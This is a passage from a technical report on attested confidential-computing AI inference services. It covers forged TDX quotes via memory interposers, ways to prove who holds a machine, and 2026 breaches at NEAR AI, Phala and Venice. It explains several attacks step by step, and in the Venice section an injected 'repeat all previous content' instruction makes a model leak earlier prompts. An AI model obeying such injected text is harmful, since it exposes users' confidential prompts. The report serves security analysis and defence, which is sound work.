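Unlike TEE.fail, which forges quotes with a stolen PCK, DDRop does not steal the key. The TDX module is Intel's own, unmodified and up to date, and the quoting enclave correctly signs what it receives from the module. The only false item is a number in memory that the module justifiably trusts.

Revocation lists and TCB recovery both deal with leaked keys, so neither addresses forgery by memory tampering. If Intel issued the server a new PCK, quotes with false measurements would chain to the new key just as they did to the old one. Intel could revoke a server's certificate if it learned that the operator had tampered with the machine. But there would be no leaked key to alert Intel, and the forged quotes would come from the machine named in the certificate.

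A stolen PCK works on any computer, whereas DDRop requires an interposer in each server that produces false quotes. Unlike a copied key, the interposer is also something an inspector could find by opening the server. These limits would hamper an outside thief more than a dishonest operator, who only needs to lie about its own servers.

Tampering with memory can let an attacker steal an attestation key as well as forge state without one. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use Battering RAM's access to SGX memory to attack SGX attestation keys.

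This kind of deception doesn't always need physical access. In 2024, *CacheWarp* showed that a malicious hypervisor on AMD processors could return parts of a VM's memory to an earlier state using software alone. *Mior* (2026) is closer to DDRop. It reroutes the AMD security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, so the startup checks pass while important memory protections remain uninitialised. The hypervisor can then read a VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Both attacks exploit AMD's designs, and neither is evidence of the same flaw in TDX. They do suggest that a vendor can't exclude all attacks of this type from its threat model just by excluding physical attacks.

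### What this would mean for a GPU service

Neither TDX case study involves a GPU, and there seems to be no published test of DDRop against GPU-backed inference. We can only deduce its effect on such a service from how the components work together, though this takes fairly few steps.

Suppose the operator forges its VM's measurement and gives that VM a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The GPU's report is valid because the GPU hasn't been tampered with. The VM generated the connection's encryption key, so the key matches the quote, and a check that binds the quote to a TLS exporter would also pass. The client then sends its prompt to the operator's program, which can misuse it as in the TEE.fail demonstration.

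TEE.fail's demonstration needed a GPU report from another computer, so a stronger link between the processor and the GPU might have exposed it. In this attack, the processor and GPU are connected in the same machine, so even TDX Connect would probably not detect it.

The debug attack would expose a legitimate VM's memory, including prompts, the server's TLS private key and the session keys it shares with the GPU. DDRop would not give access to an H100's own memory, which has no slot for an interposer.

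### Intel's and AMD's position

The researchers told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it. Both companies had already taken a position on attacks of this kind.

In October 2025, Intel disclosed that engineers at Fortanix, a confidential computing company, had reported a potential attack that used an interposer to replay memory. As with WireTap, Intel said the attack was out of scope. Intel had acknowledged the lack of replay protection in 2021, about five years before DDRop exploited it.

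AMD responded similarly to physical aliasing. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it says it plans no mitigations because the attack falls outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. By this reasoning, DDRop is out of scope for both companies.

Intel did say that cryptographic integrity could provide "additional protection" against aliasing attacks, and that the mode is available on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The mode is still worth turning on because it blocks the debug attack on other people's VMs. But it does not stop the second attack, which an operator who wants to deceive its own clients would use. KU Leuven had made the related point that Battering RAM showed the software fixes for BadRAM left the underlying hardware exposed.

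### Memory that detects old data

The older SGX design, which uses a tree of counters, would have caught both writes in the example. Each write raises a counter. Ciphertext A is tied to count 1, and after the second write the processor checks against count 2, so A fails. The attacker could also replay the old counter, but a counter one level up protects it, and so on up to the top level, which is inside the chip.

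Keysight attributes the lack of such protection to speed, because the encryption has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes per second of memory traffic. A rough calculation shows the cost in memory. If each block of counters covers eight blocks of the same size below it, the whole tree takes up

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

of the memory it protects, or about 14%. On a server with 1 TB of protected memory, that is more than 140 GB, before adding any check values. The cost in speed depends on how many counters the processor can keep in its cache. In the worst case, one read from memory requires a further read at every level of the tree, and one write requires an update at every level.

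An AI service could probably tolerate slower main memory better than most customers, because a large model's heaviest memory traffic is between the GPU and its own memory. But processor makers design server chips for all their customers, and most of those customers would have slower memory while benefiting little from the protection.

A smaller tree that covers only page tables might be a reasonable compromise, since both TDX case studies start with a stale page table and page tables are small. With one 8-byte entry for every 4,096 bytes of memory, the tables for 1 TB take up about 2 GB. That is eight times the 256 MB limit that Intel gives for its older Xeons, so covering them would take roughly one more level of counters. This would still require new chips, and it would not stop an attacker from dropping writes to a VM's ordinary data, such as the access setting in the example.

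In the meantime, Intel might be able to make the known attack harder by changing the TDX module. For instance, the TDX module could read each new page table back from the memory module before using it, and it would get old data if a write had been dropped. It would have to repeat this check after every later change to the tables, which would slow it down, and attackers could look for other writes to drop.

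## Proving who holds the machine

Because interposers are cheap, someone with a server in a garage can forge quotes that look just like those from a guarded data centre. A client therefore needs evidence of who physically controls the machine, as well as what code it runs.

Measuring a machine's location directly doesn't work well. Rezabek and colleagues point out that network delays give noisy estimates and that satellite or mobile positioning needs extra hardware. The main remedies instead rely on somebody vouching for the machine. Two of them use a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a computer started and signs that record. A virtual TPM does this in software for a virtual machine.

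| Remedy | Who vouches | What they link | What the client still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted processors | Whoever keeps the list | Processor identifiers to approved machines | The list's keeper and the site's security |
| Azure's virtual TPM certificates | Microsoft | A VM's virtual TPM to Azure | Microsoft's data centres and its software inside the VM |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner or its delegate | A platform identifier to a named owner | The signer's records and the owner's physical security |
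| Proof of Cloud | Members of an alliance | A processor identifier to an inspected machine | The witnesses, and everyone with access afterwards |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Intel and the cloud provider | A TDX quote to a TPM in the provider's data centre | The provider's certificates and physical security |

### Lists of permitted processors

The simplest remedy is for a client to accept quotes only from processors whose PCK certificates contain platform identifiers it recognises. In June 2025, three months before WireTap, *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations*, a research note from the blockchain company Flashbots, suggested tying TEEs to machines known to belong to trusted cloud providers.

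A list offers no protection if a key leaks from a machine on it. Someone who attaches an interposer to a listed server for an afternoon can take its PCK, then forge quotes anywhere with the listed identifier, and these will pass even after the interposer is gone. Any remedy that relies on the identifier in the certificate has the same weakness, so physical security has to hold for as long as the machine's keys remain valid.

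A company with a dozen servers can easily maintain such a list, but a customer of a large cloud needs the provider to supply one, because the customer's VM may run on any of thousands of machines. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that providers publish their machines' identifiers, but expect that persuading them will be the main difficulty.

### What the large clouds sign

Microsoft certifies the key of each Azure confidential VM's virtual TPM, so a client can confirm that the VM is in Azure. The Ritual engineer's post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, counts this as a real custody statement but finds the rest of Azure's evidence hard to check. Microsoft runs its own software layer, called a paravisor, inside the TEE. MRTD covers the paravisor, but the customer's software appears only in the measurements of the virtual TPM, which the paravisor manages.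 Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code but no reproducible build, so outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches the source.

As of mid-2026, Google signed no statement that a given TDX processor was in one of its data centres. It does publish signed virtual firmware, but the Ritual engineer notes that anyone can run that firmware on their own TDX machine and get a quote that looks as if it came from Google Cloud. According to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, Google also certifies its virtual TPMs, and each certificate names the VM and the customer's project. This shows that the virtual TPM is Google's, but a client also needs proof that the TDX quote came from the same machine. Google was reportedly working on linking TDX quotes to its own VM records, possibly for the end of June 2026. This may have shipped since, so clients should check what Google now offers. Google's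 Confidential Space product already issues Google-signed tokens, but it runs only packaged programs, not whole VMs.

Amazon did not offer TDX when Rezabek and colleagues compared providers. It has its own system, Nitro, in which it signs a single statement that covers the software and shows that Amazon is the operator. The statement is easy to verify, but the Ritual engineer says that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

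Smaller hosts such as OVH and OpenMetal rent out TDX servers without a custody statement. This matters for AI inference because Phala and others run on such hosts.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel has designed a standard custody statement that any host could sign, called a Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Flashbots describes how it works:

1. The owner records the permanent registration number of each processor it receives.
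2. A server generates a platform identity when it first starts. Intel signs a manifest that lists the processors belonging to that identity.
3. The owner checks the manifest against its records and signs an endorsement of the platform identity.
4. The client reads the platform identity from the attestation evidence and looks for a matching endorsement from a signer it trusts.

Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) explain in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that the client has to choose which endorsement signers to trust. Intel does not sign the endorsements or decide who may issue them. The signer and the owner can be different companies, so a client that wants them to match has to check this itself. An inference provider that owns its servers could legitimately endorse them, but the client would then learn only that the company it distrusts has the machines.

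An endorsement can also still match a server after it changes hands. An owner who sells a server should factory-reset it, which creates a new platform identity that the old endorsement doesn't match. But Flashbots points out that a stolen server keeps its identity unless the thief resets it, and that a dishonest data centre could hand over endorsed machines without resetting them.

The draft by Bronk and colleagues has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, although a signer's own certificate can be revoked. It relies mainly on expiry dates, and Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years, so a stolen server could stay trusted for years. The draft advises signers to use shorter lifetimes, and clients could refuse older endorsements.

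The Ritual engineer reported in 2026 that Intel had not yet shipped the tools. Intel also plans to eventually put endorsements inside the quote, so hosts have a reason to wait. The July 2026 draft mentions an Intel generator and verifier, so at least some of the software now exists.

### Witnesses in the data centre

Proof of Cloud is a registry for machines whose operators can't or won't sign an endorsement. zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance behind it, describes it as a shared public registry of hardware identities. Alliance members visit a machine, confirm who controls it and record its identifier. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* says that several independent members have to approve each machine.

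According to Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the software validates a quote, extracts the processor's identifier, and looks it up in a list of verified providers and a list of blocked machines. If the machine passes, the server signs a token.

This avoids relying on a single company's certificate, but an inspection shows only where a processor was on one day. Somebody could have taken its key beforehand or could attach an interposer the next week. Phala also has a conflict of interest, because it helps run the registry and needs its own machines on it. The Ritual engineer adds that inspecting every processor doesn't scale, and that the public log had no searchable interface at the time. The alliance had specified two stronger levels, one using TPM evidence and one using continuous monitoring, but had deployed neither.

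### Linking a TDX quote to a TPM

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), designed by Rezabek and colleagues, combines Intel's evidence with the cloud provider's. A TPM updates its running hashes as software starts, much as TDX does in its RTMRs, and signs them with an attestation key. The provider issues a certificate for the TPM to assure the client that the chip is in one of the provider's data centres.

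As with a GPU report, a shared nonce does not show that the TPM and the VM are in the same machine. The researchers describe a mix-and-match proxy attack that exploits this:

1. The attacker runs the client's confidential VM on a server in a garage and rents another server from a reputable cloud.
2. The client sends a nonce, and the garage server returns a genuine TDX quote containing it.
3. The attacker forwards the nonce to the rented server, whose TPM signs it.
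4. The client receives two valid signatures over its nonce and concludes that the VM is in the cloud.

DCEA adds two checks. The first compares measurements that should agree, such as TPM registers 2 to 5 and RTMR1, which cover the same kernel and boot settings. A mismatch exposes the attack, but a match doesn't prove that the evidence came from one machine, since two machines running the same software have the same values. For the second check, the VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its TDX quote, and the client accepts TPM evidence only if that key signed it.

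On a managed VM, the provider runs the virtual TPM, so the client relies on the provider to run it honestly. A customer who rents a whole server controls the hypervisor and could substitute a fake virtual TPM. To prevent this, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM program into the physical TPM at startup. The virtual TPM's key then works only if those measurements match approved software. These measurements also give the client evidence about the hypervisor, which an ownership endorsement does not. That evidence would help against attacks such as TDXploit, in which the host's software spies on a VM.

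The paper's theorem says that no outside observer can distinguish DCEA from an ideal TEE that truthfully reports being in the cloud, even if an attacker controls the host's software. The published argument is a proof sketch, and one step uses a transformation that the underlying framework states as a conjecture. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody physically tampers with the provider's servers.
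- The provider certifies only TPMs in its own data centres.
- Intel's processors isolate VMs correctly.
- Nobody can forge the hardware's signatures.

The last assumption rules out an attacker who already has a PCK from a garage server. That attacker could presumably rent a cloud server running the approved software, get a genuine TPM signature from it, and put the hash of that TPM's key in a forged TDX quote. Both of DCEA's checks would then pass.

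Some risk may remain even without a stolen PCK. In the formal protocol, the VM receives the TPM's public key through the host, so a garage host could give the VM the rented server's key instead. The defence then depends on the rented server not signing for a VM on another machine.

Checking the platform identifier against the provider's list or an ownership endorsement would catch both tricks. Rezabek and colleagues suggest combining DCEA with Intel's endorsements. For a client mainly worried about forged quotes, the endorsement seems the more important of the two.

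DCEA is fast enough to run once per connection. Over 500 runs on Google Cloud, a virtual TPM quote took about 0.3 seconds, a TDX quote about 0.05 seconds, and comparing the measurements another 0.2 seconds. The researchers put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds, which applies to a managed VM. On whole servers, rented or local, the physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and TDX 1.1 seconds, for a total of nearly two seconds if the steps run in sequence. Deployment is harder, because providers have to expose their TPMs and issue suitable certificates. Of the five clouds the researchers compared, only Google fully supported both versions.

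### How services reacted to the 2025 attacks

The WireTap researchers advised networks not to let "arbitrary entities" join as trusted nodes, and networks seem to have followed this advice. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so, rather than admitting anyone with a valid quote.

Secret Network now admits machines hosted on Azure automatically, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Other machines need to be on an approved list or be voted in. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced a joint Proof of Cloud effort. BuilderNet already accepted only approved operators.

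### Does this put the cloud operator back in charge?

One reader of the Ritual engineer's post summed it up as "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The objection has some force, because TEEs were supposed to let clients stop trusting the operator. A client that has to trust Microsoft's word that nobody is tampering with the server could also trust its word that nobody is reading the disk.

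The Ritual engineer replies that today's TEEs fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine, and that large clouds keep attackers away from their machines. The better argument is that installing an interposer is much harder than misusing an administrator's password. Google's data centres have six layers of physical access control, so several people would probably have to help or ignore it, and each of them could be a witness.

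This argument works best when the data centre and the AI provider are different companies. A small firm that rents servers from Azure can't open them, and Microsoft has little to gain from helping it cheat. The argument works less well when the AI provider owns the servers and vouches for itself.

Dionna Glaze, the former Google engineer quoted in the post, goes further and calls it a bad idea to exclude the host from the parties a client trusts. She thinks the purpose of confidential computing is to make forced disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive".

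### Insiders, supply chains and court orders

A technician with legitimate access could install an interposer during a repair. Custody evidence would not reveal this, because the machine would still be where it should be. It also would not reveal an insider's attack through software. When a VM starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain code that the VM's kernel runs with access to private memory. TDX can record the tables in RTMR0, but according to the Ritual engineer, Google publishes no signed reference values for them. A single insider with the right software privileges might be able to use the tables to attack a VM without entering a data centre.

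Tampering can also happen before a server arrives. Flashbots notes that different companies may make the hardware, assemble it and run the data center. An owner's inventory shows which processors arrived, but not whether somebody took a key or added a component on the way. Resetting a multiprocessor server on arrival should replace its platform keys, but wouldn't remove an added interposer. Rezabek and colleagues assume that machines reach the provider uncompromised.

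A government could also order a cloud company to install an interposer or to let government agents install one. The ownership endorsement would stay valid because the company would still own the machine, and a gag order could stop the company from telling customers. The Ritual engineer expects governments to prefer quieter routes, such as having the cloud company record data outside the TEE. No case of a government forcing a company to allow an interposer seems to be public.

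One machine that can read the prompts is enough to expose them, even if the service is spread across countries. The Ritual engineer suggests splitting the data so that no single machine sees all of it, but this adds delay and network traffic.

A client who fears a particular government can instead choose data centres outside its reach, if it can verify where they are. Intel's endorsement identifies an owner but not a country. Virtual TPM certificates often include the cloud region, but Rezabek and colleagues treat the region as private information and propose hiding it from the client.

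## Inference services breached while the hardware held

A genuine attestation quote from a machine in a guarded data centre identifies the code running there, but it doesn't establish that the code is safe or that customers' prompts go through it. In November 2026, an attacker exploited a bug in the attested software at NEAR AI, and Phala turned out to have been running a server in a developer bypass mode when somebody broke in. Neither attack required forged evidence or physical access to a machine.

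### Two million prompts with bait in them

A study that did not examine attestation uncovered Phala's breach. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Someone could learn these secrets only by reading the prompt, so any use of one meant that the prompt had leaked.

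*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three unnamed providers. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until the researchers told them. At one provider, a thief took every request the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic where it first arrived. Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention flag.

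Dragos also found people reading prompts without breaking in. On a marketplace it does not name, sellers who offered models at the lowest prices logged the traffic that passed through them. Attested inference, used properly, would prevent this because resellers could log only encrypted prompts.

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its service. It had also withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter is adapting the bait method to run continuously and is checking whether providers forward requests to third parties.

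By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller cites a social media post that identifies them as Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. The evidence for Phala is fairly good, because OpenRouter's announcement links to a Phala incident report, and OpenRouter sent Phala no traffic after 11 November.

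### Phala's bypass mode

Miller, citing a later, more detailed report by Phala, says the breach happened because the server was running in a developer bypass mode and the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software in a bypass mode.

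Developers use such modes to test software without the full protection, and can easily forget to turn them off. Even if Phala's other machines were producing valid quotes, those quotes would not have protected a prompt sent to the bypassed server. A client is safe from this mistake only if it encrypts each prompt to a key from a valid quote. People who used Phala through OpenRouter could not easily do that, because every company along the route of an ordinary request can read the prompt.

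Miller argues that the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. This seems right, since an intruder on a dashboard outside the TEE would have found only encrypted prompts.

Phala had suffered a separate breach earlier in the year. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in the interface that customers use to manage their confidential VMs. An attacker could replace the start-up script on somebody else's VM with one that copied the VM's secrets to an outside server. Saving the change also restarted the VM, so the new script ran immediately.

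The theft affected only customers whose VMs got their keys from Phala's "offchain" key service, not those using the "onchain" service, which is tied to a blockchain. Phala says the attestation chain was unaffected, but a changed measurement protects customers only if some program refuses to continue when it detects one. The offchain service probably released keys without checking that the VM's owner had approved the new script.

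### An open control route at NEAR AI

NEAR AI's prompts did go to attested code, but the code had a hole in it. The company serves models with SGLang, an open-source program that runs inside the TEE. SGLang has control routes, which are web addresses for administrators, and one of them replaces the model's weights while the server is running. Miller explains how an attacker used such a route:

1. The route converts the data it receives into running code, so SGLang's developers meant it to sit behind an administrator's password. NEAR AI never set one.
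2. NEAR AI relied on its own proxy, a program that screens incoming requests, to keep outsiders away from the control routes. A bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.
3. SGLang ran the attacker's code inside the TEE, where prompts are in plaintext.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have watched the server process requests, including confidential ones. The attacker also moved from that server into the rest of the company's systems. A TEE stops the host from seeing inside it, but doesn't prevent a program inside from connecting to other machines over the network. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product. Another 18 customers lost chat histories, settings and AI agent logs from an older system that had no TEE.

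Attestation would probably not have revealed any of this. NEAR AI publishes its configuration files, so anyone could see that the password was missing. A quote that matched those files correctly showed that the server was running the published configuration, which left a control route open. The attacker's code arrived after startup, and the attacker had no reason to record it in the runtime registers.

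NEAR AI fixed the bug on all its inference servers, replaced its credentials and published its report on 9 November. In the report, NEAR AI candidly explains why the TEE did not help, but doesn't say how many people's prompts were exposed. The report mentions only 8 November, while Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that NEAR AI has not said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. The browser company Brave runs some of its Leo assistant's chats on NEAR AI's protected machines, and NEAR AI has not said whether the attacker could see those chats.

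### The reply key at Venice

Venice tells customers that their own device encrypts each prompt and that only the TEE can decrypt it. The TEE must also encrypt its answer, so it needs a public key from the customer. In Venice's format, which NEAR AI designed and Phala kept as an older option, that key travels in a plain header outside the encrypted message.

According to Miller, Venice's own server rewrites the header on every request. A dishonest employee or an intruder could use that server to substitute a different key and read the answers. KTibow, a security researcher who traces which companies really serve resold models, reported in November 2026 that this undermines the encryption.

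The prompts may not be safe either. KTibow says Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to "repeat all previous content" into a conversation. This is presumably possible because anybody can encrypt a message with the TEE's public key. The model would then copy the customer's earlier prompts into its answer, which whoever had substituted the reply key could decrypt.

Attestation can't detect the substitution because the measured code runs as its developers wrote it and encrypts the answer to whatever key it receives. The obvious fix is to put the reply key inside the encrypted message, where nobody along the way can change it. Miller describes the flaw as an opening for an attacker but does not report that anyone has used it. Venice does not seem to have replied publicly.

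### Inputs that no reference value covers

The reply key is one input from outside the TEE that changes what the trusted code does. Another is the set of ACPI tables that the host gives a confidential VM at startup to describe its hardware.

The programs in these tables are written in a language called AML, and the kernel runs them with an interpreter. *A Threat Modeling Framework for Evaluating Computing Platforms Against Architectural Attacks* noted in 2018 that such programs can run arbitrary code and act as a rootkit, malicious software hidden deep in a system. This is a modest concern on an ordinary computer, where the tables come from the machine's own firmware, but a confidential VM gets them from the host, which it is supposed to resist.

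The BadAML attack exploits this. AML programs are allowed to read and write memory addresses because software controls many devices this way. A malicious host adds an AML program that writes to the kernel's memory, and the VM runs it during startup. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the VM itself does the writing. The virtual firmware and the kernel file are unchanged, so MRTD and RTMR1 still match their reference values.

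A malicious table would change RTMR0 if the firmware records the tables there. But the tables also vary for legitimate reasons, such as the amount of memory in the VM, which makes the right value hard to predict. A client that skips RTMR0 is open to BadAML even if all the other registers match their reference values. The service could instead supply fixed tables as part of the measured software, or stop the interpreter from accessing the VM's private memory.

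### What an auditor does

Most customers have no time to look for flaws like these, so they depend on people who do. An audit of an attested service goes roughly like this:

1. **Fetch the evidence.** The auditor requests the quote and the GPU report as a client would, and checks the signatures. Public logs, where they exist, show what ran on earlier dates.
2. **Match the hashes.** The auditor looks up which published version of the source code each measurement is supposed to represent.
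3. **Rebuild the binaries.** The auditor compiles that version and compares the result. Small differences, such as a timestamp or a newer copy of a library, change the hash, so the provider has to fix the exact version of every tool and component.
4. **Look for gaps.** The auditor searches for settings, scripts, keys or network routes that the host can change without changing the evidence.

The first three steps are largely mechanical, and a program could repeat them for every release. The fourth step takes judgement, and the first three would not have caught the flaws at NEAR AI or Venice.

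The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July, dozens in all. Miller says teemoon came very close to catching the NEAR AI flaw. In August it noted that SGLang's control routes had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. But it missed that one of the routes could run code and that the proxy let outside requests through.

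In Venice's case, four volunteer reviews since March covered the relevant code but missed the flaw in the reply key. One was Miller's own and two were by Juraj Bednar, who built a program that encrypts Venice requests on the user's computer. Bednar did find other problems, and wrote in August that Venice's design did not, in its current form, guarantee that data is encrypted end to end or that nobody logs it (Bednar, 2026).

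These reviewers were mostly unpaid. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice share. In that audit, zkSecurity reviewed dstack, the underlying toolkit, in 2025. He also knows of no private inference provider that offers bug bounties for reporting flaws in this software. Such services can be professionally reviewed. Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues (2026) had full access to a rival service's source code for their audit, *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure*, which included the enclave, the attestation and the cloud configuration.

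Published source code is still an advantage of these services. It let outsiders trace the NEAR AI attack to particular lines in public files, which they could not have done if the provider had published nothing. But attackers can read the same files, and in November they got further with them than the volunteers had.

### Known breaches and unseen forgeries

After TEE.fail, Phala (2025) stressed that the attack required physical access to a server and told customers that they remained fully protected. Phala's two known breaches since then came through a management interface and a dashboard, and NEAR AI's came through a web request. Every publicly known theft from an attested inference service seems to have happened in a similar way, without breaking the hardware. Researchers made all the known forgeries of Intel's evidence.

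Two cases complicate that comparison. Sacra's *Enclave Signing Keys Undermine TEEs*, a business research note, describes a June 2026 theft from Taiko, a blockchain network. The attacker used an enclave's signing key to forge proofs that released real assets. The key belonged to Taiko's application, not to Intel's attestation chain.

The other case is a bug in dcap-qvl, Phala's library for checking Intel quotes. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The library downloaded the description of Intel's genuine quoting enclave without checking Intel's signature on it, so an attacker could alter the description and get a false quoting enclave accepted. That enclave could presumably sign any measurements, without an interposer or a stolen key. Version 0.3.9 fixed the bug in January 2026, and there seems to be no report of anyone exploiting it.

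Software breaches are probably more common than forgeries, not just easier to notice. Anyone on the internet can try a web request, whereas extracting a key from the memory bus takes a server, an interposer and some skill. Phala was one of the three removed providers, though Miller notes that TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. They are therefore overrepresented, but three cases are too few to show that attested services are worse than others.

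The public record contains much less about dishonest operators. The attackers in these cases were outsiders who downloaded accounts and tried out stolen keys, and three providers still failed to notice them. When an operator forges a quote for its own server, there is no intrusion to detect, the operator has no reason to report itself, and its clients see only valid signatures.

Fake keys and links planted in prompts could expose some of these operators, whether or not the attestation quote is genuine, but only if the thief uses them. An operator who read prompts for business information, or stored them to train a model, could do so without using any of the fake keys or links.

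## What each failure costs in confidentiality and in correctness

If an operator forges an attestation quote to read a prompt and substitute a cheaper model, the customer may detect the substitution later by running the prompt again on another machine, but can't undo the disclosure of the prompt. How much a failure harms the customer therefore depends on whether they care more about confidentiality or correctness.

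### Five kinds of failure

In the table below, the "prompts" columns cover the secrecy of both prompts and answers, and the "answers" columns cover whether the named model produced the answers. "Past" means before the failure began.

| Failure | Past prompts | Future prompts | Model weights | Past answers | Future answers | Chance of detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked device key | Safe if the service kept no copies and erased its session keys | Readable on any connection the thief can redirect | Lost if a key server accepts a forged quote | Still correct, but old quotes no longer prove it | Thief can replace them | Very low | Revoke the key and stop the next theft |
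| Forged measurement | Same as above | Readable on the tampered server | Lost if a key server accepts the false quote | Still correct, but that server's quotes are doubtful | Attacker can replace them on that server | Low, unless somebody inspects the server | Remove the interposer; new chips in the long run |
| Memory readable but not writable | Readable if still in memory | Readable in whole or in part | Lost if the attacker reads them or their key | Still correct | Correct until the attacker reads a signing key | Low | Patch or new chips, then new secrets |
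| Flawed attested code | Readable if stored or still in memory | Readable until the fix | Lost if the attacker copies them out | Still correct | Attacker can change them | Moderate | New release; clients refuse the old one |
| Dishonest vendor root | Safe if the service kept no copies and erased its session keys | Readable by anyone the vendor helps to redirect connections | Lost if a key server accepts a false quote | Still correct, but quotes no longer prove it | Attacker can replace them | Very low | Stop using the vendor's chips |

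Someone who steals a device key, such as Intel's PCK, can sign quotes but can't decrypt old traffic, because clients never encrypt anything with that key. But if a key server unlocks stored chats or model weights for any machine with a valid quote, the thief can forge one and get the weights or read years of conversations. The thief can also read new prompts wherever they can redirect a connection, and an operator who steals its own server's key doesn't need to redirect anything. Revoking the key achieves little if the thief can extract its replacement too, as with TEE.fail.

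A forged measurement does similar damage, but an attack like DDRop works only on servers that contain an interposer. Removing the interposer stops the forgery but doesn't undo the loss of the weights, because a single false quote is enough to get their decryption key.

An attacker who can only read memory may see prompts directly, as in the attack on tokenizers, or may have to find the keys first. Old prompts are at risk if the server has kept them in memory, which AI services often do to save work when a conversation continues. The weights are also at risk, because they or their key pass through the VM on the way to the GPU. The answers stay correct unless the attacker finds a signing key, which would let them forge quotes and replace answers. After the repair, the operator has to replace every secret that was in memory, not just the ones it knows the attacker read.

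Flawed code exposes whatever the program can reach, as in the NEAR AI case. An intruder can read prompts as they arrive, open stored chats and alter answers. Copying out hundreds of gigabytes of weights takes longer, and a network monitor might catch it. This failure is more likely to be detected than the others because outsiders can read published code and intruders often leave traces in logs. It is also the easiest to repair, since the operator can publish a corrected release and clients can reject the old measurement.

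A dishonest vendor can do the same damage as a key thief without touching a server, if somebody helps it intercept connections. Detecting this would probably take a whistleblower, and the service would then have to replace its machines.

### Why a leak is worse than a wrong answer

A customer who receives a wrong answer has both the prompt and the answer and can ask somebody else to check them, whereas any evidence of a leak is with the thief. Wrong answers can still do harm, because a customer may act on one long before anyone checks it.

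The losses also fall on different people. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping users' data secret and keeping the model secret as independent goals that need separate designs. If a service's protection fails for a week, a user's prompts from that week are exposed. The model's owner can lose control of all the weights in a single theft, since whoever has them can copy them and run them anywhere.

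Confidentiality depends on the integrity of the code, because an operator who can change the program can make it copy prompts. As Gloria Z puts it, "you can't have privacy without integrity". But as with the relay attacks, someone may be reading the prompts even when the answers are correct.

### Recorded traffic and old quotes

Suppose an attacker records a service's encrypted traffic for a year and then breaks into one of its confidential VMs. Whether the attacker can read the recordings depends on which keys the VM still has.

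In a typical TLS 1.3 connection, the client and server each create a temporary key pair. They use the two pairs to compute a shared secret, then derive the session keys from it. They erase the temporary keys and the secret when they no longer need them. The server's long-term key only signs the handshake, so someone who steals it later can impersonate the server but can't decrypt past sessions. This protection of past sessions is called forward secrecy.

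If clients encrypt their prompts directly to a public key named in the quote, one private key can decrypt all of those prompts. If the VM uses the same key for 90 days, an attacker who steals it on the last day can read up to 90 days of recorded prompts. If the VM makes a new key every hour and erases the old one, the attacker can read at most an hour of them. But each new key needs a new quote, so a service that stores attestation results to save time has a reason to keep its keys longer. Clients can see how often the public key changes, but somebody has to read the measured code to check that the VM erases the old private keys.

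Forward secrecy protects old prompts if a key leaks later, but old quotes have no similar protection. A nonce lets the client who chose it confirm that a quote is recent, but nobody else can use it to date the quote. Suppose a company saves a quote from March to show later which code it was running, and the server's key leaks in June. Anyone with the key can then forge a quote with the March nonce and any measurements they like. An outsider can't distinguish the forgery from the genuine quote, so neither is evidence of what the company was running in March.

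An independent timestamp can keep the genuine quote useful as evidence. When the server produces the quote, the company sends a hash of it to a timestamping service or a public log that the company doesn't control. If the log entry predates the leak, whoever stole the key in June cannot have forged that quote.

It is hard to know when the key leaked. An operator who extracts its own server's key could forge a quote and have it timestamped the same day. A timestamp doesn't help against a dishonest vendor either, since the vendor could have forged quotes at any time. For TDX, a timestamp from before October 2025 is better evidence than a later one, because nobody had published a way to extract a key from a fully updated TDX system by then.

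### Five operators with a 2% risk each

Suppose a client sends the same prompt to five operators, each with an independent 2% chance of being dishonest or compromised over some period. The chance that at least one exposes the prompt is
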